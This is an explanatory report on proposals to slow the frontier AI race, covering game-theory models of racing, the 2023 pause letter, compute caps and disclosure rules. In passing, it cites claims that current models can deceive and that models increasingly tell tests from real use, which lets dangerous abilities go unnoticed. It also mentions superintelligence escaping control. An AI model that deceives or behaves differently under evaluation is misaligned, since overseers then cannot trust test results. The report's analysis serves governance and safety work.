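# Slowing the frontier AI race by capping the strongest systems or opening their development to public view

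## What capping and public visibility mean, and why one company cannot slow down alone

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not it has been released. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and several Chinese companies are some way behind. These companies are in a race, meaning that each takes less care than it would prefer because it fears a rival will get ahead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

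There are two main kinds of proposals for slowing the race. One caps the strongest systems, usually by limiting the computing power that goes into them or what they can do. The other makes development visible, so that rivals, auditors or the public can see how far each company has got and how carefully it is working. Both aim at pacing, which means deliberately controlling when developers build more capable models, without necessarily stopping.

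### How developers build a frontier model

A model starts as a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result with narrower examples and with rewards for good answers. Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model. Running it to get answers or work is called inference, which also needs more computing power than it used to because recent models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning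 before they answer.

Compute is the processing power that all of this takes. For a training run, it is usually measured as the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, or FLOP. The largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the peak speed of one Nvidia H800 chip at about 10^15 FLOP a second and assume that pre-training achieves 15 to 35% of that speed. At a third of peak speed, a hundred thousand of these chips would need around six months to match the Grok 4 run.

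Before the final training run that produces a named model, companies run smaller experiments, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. These figures cover only three companies and measure dollars rather than computing operations, but they suggest that a limit on final training runs alone would leave most research spending untouched. Serving customers also takes a large share of compute. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

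### Why speed may leave safety work behind

New abilities sometimes appear in models without warning, researchers poorly understand how models work inside, and tests before release do not reliably predict what a system will do in use. All three problems take time to work on. Governments also face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may produce useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. Faster progress makes the dilemma worse, because the next generation of models is already in use when evidence about the previous one arrives. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello.

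By September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was arguing for a slowdown. His main reason, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive or act on their own in any serious way, which left safety researchers little to study. Today's models do, and he believes that an extra year or two to study them, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the danger. This is the judgement of someone who runs one of the racing companies, and nobody has measured how much safer an extra year would make AI.

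### The race as a game between two companies

A company that believes all this may still find it hard to slow down alone. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the research institute RAND, model this difficulty in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Their players are two countries, but the same reasoning applies to two companies. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop fast or slow. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Whoever builds it first gets a prize *A*, and the other gets a smaller prize *B*. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first, but a slow company facing a fast one has a lower chance, *x*. If either goes fast, both suffer an expected harm *c* from a system built in haste.

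For example, if *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = ¼, two slow companies can each expect 6, the average of the two prizes. If only one company goes fast, it has a three-in-four chance of winning the 10, so it expects 8 minus the harm, while the slow company expects 4 minus the harm. Two fast companies each expect 6 minus the harm. The table gives one company's expected payoff for a small harm and a larger one.

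| This company | Its rival | Payoff if the harm is 1 | Payoff if the harm is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 6 | 6 |
| Fast | Slow | 7 | 5 |
| Fast | Fast | 5 | 3 |
| Slow | Fast | 3 | 1 |

When the harm is 1, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that goes fast gets 7 instead of 6 if its rival goes slow, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival goes fast. Each therefore goes fast whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 5 when they could have had 6 by going slow. A promise to go slow would do little here, because each company gains by breaking its own.

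When the harm is 3, the two companies are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Going fast against a slow rival now yields 5 instead of 6, so neither has any reason to cheat. But if one goes fast, the other still does better by going fast too, which yields 3, than by going slow, which yields 1. Both going slow and both going fast are therefore stable outcomes, and a company that would much rather go slow may still race because it doubts the other will go slow.

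How sure a company must be that its rival will go slow depends on the prize and the harm. The extra prize it can expect from speeding past a slow rival is *g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 in this example. Against a slow rival, restraint is worth *c* − *g* more than speed; against a fast one, it is worth *g* less. If the rival is slow with probability *q*, restraint is the better bet when *q*(*c* − *g*) > (1 − *q*)*g*, which simplifies to *q* > *g*/*c*. With a harm of 3, a company has to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will go slow. With a harm of 6, it has to be more than one-third sure. If the harm is below 2, speed is the better bet however sure the company is, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

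People who study the race disagree about which game-theory model fits it. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* took the pessimistic view that it is a prisoner's dilemma, which is also the usual view among those who want to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a trust dilemma better describes states racing to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They say a technology powerful enough to be worth racing for would also be powerful enough to provoke a war, escape its makers' control or wreck the constitution of the country that built it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a partly similar case and adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

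The argument depends on the players sharing that view of the danger. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible may see no dilemma. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely expect 59 points each, and two who never do expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping a final disaster. Mutual caution therefore gives the higher expected score only when the risk of that disaster exceeds about 13%. For companies, the *c* in the formula is also only the harm that the deciding company expects to bear, which may be far smaller than the harm to everyone else. Two firms can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even when the public would benefit enormously from their slowing down.

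### What each remedy changes

A cap that nobody can break removes the fast option, so only the first row of the table remains and each company gets 6 in either game. A weaker cap leaves the option open but penalizes it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an expected penalty of more than 1 is enough to make a company content to go slow as long as its rival does, and one of more than 2 makes slow the better choice whatever the rival does. The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the penalty. A penalty of 10 with a one-in-twenty chance of detection is an expected penalty of only 0.5, which is too small to stop the race, so a cap needs some visibility to have any effect.

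Visibility by itself changes what each side believes about the other, not the numbers in the table. In the assurance game, the only thing missing is confidence that the other side will hold back. Katzke and Futerman give an example. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US holds back, with equally bad results. The US will build, even though it takes the danger seriously. But the 20% is a guess about a rival, and inspection could change it. If it fell to 5%, the US would do better to wait.

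In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspection achieves nothing, because a company that knows its rival is slow still earns 7 by going fast. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt. The reverse does not hold, so a proposal that relies on openness alone assumes that the race is a stag hunt.

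Real companies choose their speed repeatedly, so visibility can also remove the gain from a secret advantage. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or stop at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. If that risk is low, the firms cannot keep holding capability to the pace of safety research, however quickly each learns what the other is doing. If the risk is high, they can, even when they learn late. At intermediate levels of risk, they can only if they learn soon enough. A firm's internal models stay hidden until release, so a firm that secretly speeds up has that long to build a lead before its rival can respond. If safety advances at half of full speed and models stay hidden for six months,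 that firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company. Amodei has committed Anthropic to this step. Visibility makes a joint slowdown possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual racing remains a possible outcome in their model at every length of delay.

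The threat of retaliation also weakens as AGI gets closer. In the repeated version of the RAND game, Abraham and colleagues find that fear of permanent retaliation can keep both sides moving slowly while AGI still looks distant, provided that mutual restraint leaves them better off along the way than mutual haste. When AGI could arrive in the next round, one side's sprint may decide the race before the other can retaliate.

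### What a law could cap

Training compute is the simplest thing to cap. A regulator can state the limit in FLOP, and a developer can calculate before training whether a planned run will exceed it. But algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, lets developers get more ability from the same compute every year. Developers can also get around the limit by training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) or by spreading a run over many sites. For this reason, Anthropic has proposed disclosure rules that start with compute thresholds and later move to capability thresholds, as reported in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

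A cap on research compute would cover the experiments that a limit on final training runs misses. But inspectors would have to tell research apart from ordinary service to customers, since both can run on the same chips.

A capability cap directly limits the abilities people fear, such as breaking into well-defended networks or doing AI research unaided. It depends on tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. The tests also happen only after at least part of the training is over. A ceiling on assessed risk is the most flexible of these options because it weighs ability against safeguards, so a strong model with good security might pass where a weaker one with no security would fail. It also leaves the most room for argument over who assesses the risk.

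### What companies can show, and to whom

Twelve companies issued or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. Anthropic's proposal would add test results for high-risk models, a risk report at least every six months, notice of serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days, and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the company. A developer could go further and let outsiders test its models, including those it uses only internally, which outsiders know least about. Publishing its research as it happens would go further still.

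Who receives the information matters as much as what it contains. An incident report to a regulator can prompt an investigation, but it gives a rival no assurance unless the regulator passes something on. A published safety policy lets the public hold a company to its commitments but reveals little about how fast the company is moving, which is what a rival needs to know. Auditors can check a company's speed and confirm it to rivals without revealing its methods. Open research gives rivals the clearest view of a company's work, but they also learn the most from it. Arms control has long had the same problem. Inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that they threaten the security of the inspected side, a point Katzke and Futerman take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman.

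Critics argue mainly that both kinds of proposal are unenforceable and counterproductive. They say a company or state can hide its work, move it elsewhere or reach the same ability with less compute. They also say careful developers would comply and lose the lead to those that did not, a fear about China that Axios found among American companies and policymakers.

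## 2013–2023: models of how knowledge of rivals affects safety

In an assurance game, letting each side see that the other is going slowly can end a race. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the first formal models of an AI race, found that developers may take less care when they know more about each other's abilities. Over the next ten years, other researchers found that this depends on how close the race is, how much luck decides it, and whether developers can see a rival's behaviour as well as its ability.

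### A race in which care costs speed

In the 2013 model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team randomly draws a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner switches an AI on.

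A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, teams don't mind who wins, while at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, and a larger µ makes ability matter more compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if µ is 0.5 and very little if µ is 10.

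All teams choose their safety levels at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

### How a close rival limits the leader's safety

Suppose that two teams know both capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, its rival can win only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the rival, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

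(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants both to win and to avoid a disaster, so it picks the highest safety level that meets this condition. That level is its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. The same formula applies to races with more teams, where the lead is measured over the second-place team.

For example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4, and so a 60% chance of disaster. The leader cannot reduce this risk by being more careful. If it raised its safety level to 0.5, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.3. The rival would prefer this to holding back, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.3 instead of 0.25. The chance of disaster would then be about 70%.

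With the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 would allow complete safety, while two exactly equal teams would take no precautions at all.

### What changes when teams know less

When *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), again capped at 1.

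A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses safety level *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to the same cap, so weaker teams take more risk.

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, worked out from these formulas.

| Enmity | Highest possible capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
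| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Two examples, both with an enmity of 0.5, show how public information can do harm or good. In the first, the teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own capability, both feel strong enough to take full precautions. If they can see how close they are, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2. In the second, the capabilities are 0.5 and 0.05. If the leader knows only that its own capability is low, it chooses a safety level of 0.33. If it can see how far ahead it is, it chooses 0.9.

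When ability matters a lot, the harmful case is more common. Under private information, a reckless team wins only if every team is weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ^*n*. Under public information, two closely matched strong teams are enough, and that probability shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. Adding competitors can also have opposite effects under the two conditions. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five raises the danger under public information from about 10% to 22%, because the top two are likely to be closer. Under private information, the danger falls from 3% to about 1%, because the winner is likely to be stronger.

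Complete ignorance is the safest state in the model, but nobody can choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, since they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. A company that tests its own models is no longer in that position, but it can choose whether to let others see the results.

### Which kinds of openness tighten a race

Developers can reveal more than their capabilities. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) examined separately how each kind of openness would affect the final stages of a race to superintelligence.

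His main worry is about sharing code and scientific findings. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data still separate developers, so more of them end up near the frontier. Suppose that making a system controllable takes six more months after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work, but a developer in a tight race would lose the lead to someone less careful. A safety measure that makes the AI a hundred times slower creates the same problem.

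The harm from openness depends on timing. If advanced AI is still far off, anything a developer publishes now will have spread by the final stage anyway, so a developer could start open and become closed later. But Bostrom argues that openness a developer can reverse does not credibly commit it to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, which is one of the main reasons for wanting openness. He also grants that open science makes it less likely that a small group will capture those benefits.

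He is much more favourable to openness about safety methods, provided it does not reveal too much else. Outsiders may help more with safety than with performance, because a developer soon notices when its system performs badly but can fool itself for a long time about whether the system is safe.

He also approves of openness about goals, plans and governance, because rivals who expect to gain from the leader's success have less reason to rush. He suggests that developers hold each other's stock, run joint research projects and perhaps let a neutral third party monitor progress. In the 2013 model, publishing code shrinks the lead, while openness about goals reduces enmity. If a developer did both, and the lead and enmity each halved, its safety level would not change.

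Bostrom writes that openness about capabilities helps society prepare and shows a government when it might need to step in. But he cites the 2013 result as a reason to think it could also worsen the race, even if it revealed nothing about how to build AI. Inspection schemes mostly report on capability and conduct and can keep technical methods secret, so they avoid his main objection to open science, but they could still worsen the race by revealing capabilities. His paper gives arguments but no data, and he calls its conclusions tentative.

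### When luck helps decide the winner

In the 2013 model, the slightest edge wins the whole race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. Two states again trade safety for performance, but the one with the better performance *k* (capability minus safety) wins only with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

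The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the formula for the leader's safety again becomes lead divided by enmity.

The case against public information is weaker when luck helps decide the winner. If cutting corners only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, two evenly matched states have less reason to do it, so the close races that made public information dangerous become much safer. As luck matters more, races with private information also become safer, but more slowly. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. When *m* is 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.2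 wins about 77% of the time. However decisive the race, knowing no one's capability is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own.

They expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily to finish first. By this reasoning, making capabilities public helps most at the start of a race and does most harm near the end. Races to improve an existing technology are also more decisive. Each new frontier model is largely a scaled-up and refined version of the last, which suggests that the race between AI companies is more decisive now than in 2013.

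Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country rushed to build its own missiles. Better information in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with 40 in the United States. Credible disclosure might have calmed this race. But the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 sped the Americans up by showing them that they had a close rival. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its neighbours.

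These cases fit the model, but they do not test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations. In the missile case, the United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead but still went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so false beliefs about the Soviet arsenal cannot explain most of the build-up.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a laggard out

In the models described so far, information about a rival only affects how much risk each side takes. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, asked whether a leader could share its knowledge with a laggard in exchange for the laggard staying out of the race. They based the idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

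Two states accumulate AI knowledge over many rounds. In each round, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both states. One discovery, unknown in advance, will bring transformative AI, a breakthrough large enough to change the strategic balance. The first state to reach it gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Earlier discoveries also have ordinary value, which only the leader gets unless it shares them.

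Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently. The laggard gets technology without having to develop it, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Accidents are also less frequent because only one side is experimenting.

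Whether both sides will accept the deal depends on the gap between them and on the value of ordinary discoveries. If that value is low, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out, sometimes without receiving anything in return. If it is very high, no deal can hold. In between, when the stakes of transformative AI are also high, Stafford and Trager find a "Goldilocks" effect, in which the gap must be neither too small nor too large. In one of their numerical examples, the deal works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader three or more ahead would rather keep its discoveries and race. When they reduce the loser's loss from 4 to 1 per round, the deal fails at every gap because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

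Paying a laggard in cash to hold back sometimes fails where sharing discoveries with it works. Cash lets the gap grow, so the laggard's threat to rejoin the race weakens until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuses the deal. Shared discoveries keep it close enough for its threat to remain credible. Total research transparency, the July 2026 plan to publish nearly all frontier research, would remove this incentive to hold back, since a laggard would receive the discoveries either way.

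For some parameter values, the deal holds even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, especially when transformative AI is many rounds away or accidents would do great damage. It can also hold if the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, in which case the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. Stafford and Trager test these two cases separately, so their results do not cover a race in which neither side can see what the other is doing.

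Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons objected to the American and Soviet draft, and the final 1968 version promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. The political scientist Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was such a trade, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. A laggard in AI might also use what it receives to prepare for a later sprint.

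### Which results survive weaker assumptions

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing developer's systems can fail too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count for part of overall safety, the danger rose under every kind of information. Each state has less reason to be careful because part of its care goes to protecting an AI that its rival may own. By their formula, the 0% in the first row of the table rises to 50% if the winner's and loser's precautions count equally.

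Safety precautions may also slow a team less than the model assumes. If full precautions took only half as much off a team's score, the leader's safety level would be twice its lead divided by the enmity, and the 60% chance of disaster in the earlier example would fall to 20%. Precautions that slow teams less therefore reduce the risk even if nobody becomes less hostile. Making the technology itself safer is a less reliable way to reduce risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either use a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A modest safety improvement can tempt them to use a more powerful and more dangerous version, which raises the overall risk. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the overall risk.

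A large lead does not always make a race safer. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a capable laggard facing a bitter rival may gamble on using a risky version early, and the danger falls if the laggard catches up. A lopsided race is safer than a close one if enmity is only moderate or the laggard is too weak to have much chance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, the 2026 experiment in which people played a simplified AI race, offers some support for the idea that laggards act recklessly. Its exploratory analyses link unsafe choices to a player's position in the race, and even more strongly to the opponent's previous move. If companies behave like these players, seeing a rival cut corners will make them more likely to do the same.

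The most robust result is that enmity does harm. More of it never makes a race safer in either of the two later models that vary it. Both models hold enmity fixed during the race, but Bostrom expects some kinds of openness to reduce it. In the table, going from private to public information at an enmity of 1 raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. If the same openness also halved enmity, the chance would instead fall to 23%. No study covered here measures whether openness reduces enmity between real competitors.

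The 2013 model's assumption of a single decisive contest matters most for proposals to slow AI down, because it leaves no time for one side to respond to the other. Stafford and Trager argue that information is harmful in that model because teams know exactly what they must do to beat each other, and a tiny advantage decides the race. When a race goes on for many rounds, information also lets each side reward restraint and punish cheating.

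*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that even this benefit has limits. In its model, two firms push AI forward until each decides to stop for good, and every advance risks a disaster that would ruin both. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop after a limited time. If they learn of each other's decision to stop too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes.

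When each firm has only moderate trust that its rival would ever stop, faster detection can at first make things worse. A firm that will soon hear of its rival's stop can wait for that news instead of stopping first, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only once detection is fast enough, so a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than no improvement.

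## 2023–2024: the pause letter and the first limits on training compute

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), signed by more than a thousand researchers and executives, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It asked developers to act together, whereas in the race models each developer decides alone how careful to be. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the date on the letter.

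The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer. If companies could not arrange one quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent auditors to check them. Governments would set up AI regulators and start tracking large pools of computing power. Other AI work could continue, and OpenAI would not have to withdraw GPT-4.

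More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported on it for *Fortune*. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. The count later passed 31,000, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the best-known signatories.

Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* noted that the companies kept training. Musk said in June that he had never expected anyone to agree and only wanted his view on the record, according to Fortune (2023). xAI, which he founded that year, later trained Grok 4 in the largest known training run. Governments reacted more than companies did. By September the EU had toughened its draft AI law and the US Congress had held hearings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).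 But the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained in the same piece that no new laws had passed. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, said the "steering wheel and brakes" for AI did not yet exist.

Amodei's objection to a pause, that the models of 2023 gave safety researchers too little to study, seems right for research on models that deceive or act independently. But the letter's signatories also wanted auditors, safety rules and regulators, and work on those could start without more advanced models. In *Coordinated pausing* (September 2023), Alaga and Schuett could name only one organisation, ARC Evals, that seemed able to test several developers' models for dangerous abilities. Six months would have been a short time to build more such organisations.

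The pause proposed in the letter would have been hard to verify. From outside, a company that had stopped training would have looked much like one that kept training and delayed its next release. The limit on how powerful a model could be was also vague, since a developer cannot be sure how powerful a model will be until it has trained it.

### Why compute became the thing to limit

A developer knows in advance roughly how much compute a training run will take. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI.

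Large training runs are detectable because they take place in data centres that draw a lot of power. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres worldwide in 2023 were in the size class that developers used for models like GPT-4. Satellite images can reveal most of these buildings, but not what the chips inside are doing.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

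Compute can also be measured. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but has no comparable way to measure the talent of a company's researchers.

Very few companies make AI chips. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the main kind used for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. AI chips for data centres made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so rules for them could avoid affecting ordinary computing.

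The case for limiting training compute depends on compute being important to progress. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues report in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same research, that the compute used to train leading AI systems grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. They also note that several of the research's nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI, and think readers are right to be suspicious of that.

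Sastry and colleagues argue for rules on training as well as use because a finished model is hard to contain. One copy runs on relatively few chips, and a thief or a careless developer can spread the weights anywhere. A model can also do damage inside the company that built it, before any customers use it.

### Counting the operations in a training run

To limit training compute, regulators need a way to calculate it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a standard approximation for large language models:

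*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (mainly the network's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more. The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter helps to process every token.

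Training compute in FLOP is about 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7×10^13) takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7×10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) lists 1.59×10^26 FLOP for a trillion parameters and 26.5 trillion tokens, the same figure the formula gives.

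An inspector can estimate a training run's compute without knowing anything about the model, using the number of chips, their speed and the running time. The same figures can be used to estimate the cost. Nvidia H100 chips running at 30% of their peak speed take about 94 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. At the rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues assume, the run would cost about $520 million.

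Whoever sets a compute limit also has to decide which operations count toward it. The European Commission counts the compute a developer spends on generating private training data, even data it later discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger parent model from which a developer distils a smaller one. The last exemption would matter less under a cap, because the cap would also forbid training a parent model above the limit, unless someone outside the cap's reach had trained it.

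### A global cap and a single international project

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty with two compute thresholds. States would ban anyone, including their own armed forces, from developing, possessing or using AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems above 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they use.

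Both thresholds are low. Training GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, by the estimate that Sastry and colleagues use, which is twenty times the cap. OpenAI would have had to withdraw it, since the ban covers use as well as training. The European Commission gives training compute figures for eight widely used small models, with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, and even the one that took the least compute used 75 times the lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP.

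The draft treaty also has a technical flaw in that it defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now do most of their training with shorter, less precise numbers, so the definition, read literally, would leave most of the computation uncounted. The Commission avoids this problem by counting every operation equally, whatever its precision.

In October 2023, shortly before an international AI safety summit in Britain, Miotti's *Taking control* made two further proposals. One was a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a secure laboratory run jointly by its member states. Only MAGIC could train models above the cap, and it would use them to study how to control advanced AI. It would also adjust the thresholds and maintain a system for stopping training runs or withdrawing models in an emergency. Governments would hold drills, for instance by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few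 minutes.

The other proposal would require developers working between the two thresholds to prove that a system was safe before building it. Operators of American nuclear reactors, for example, must show that a plant would add less than 0.1% to cancer risks nearby. Miotti thought the policies that AI companies were then adopting had this backwards, because they let development continue until a test found danger. But he admits that AI experts do not know how to show that an AI system is safe. If regulators applied the requirement strictly, no developer could meet it, and companies would in effect be capped at 10^21 FLOP.

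Miotti hoped that one major country would cap training compute immediately and that most of the leading AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit. Members would get technical help, and non-members would face export controls on chips. The offer of help resembles the bargain that Stafford and Trager modelled, in which a laggard stays out of the race in return for knowledge. Governments did not adopt the plan, but campaigners proposed new treaty drafts in 2025.

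### Thresholds that only trigger duties

Governments that adopted compute thresholds in this period used them to decide which developers had to report. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, five times what GPT-4 had taken. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences such as DNA, because a much smaller model might help someone design a weapon. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and requires the model's developer to notify the European Commission and meet extra safety obligations.

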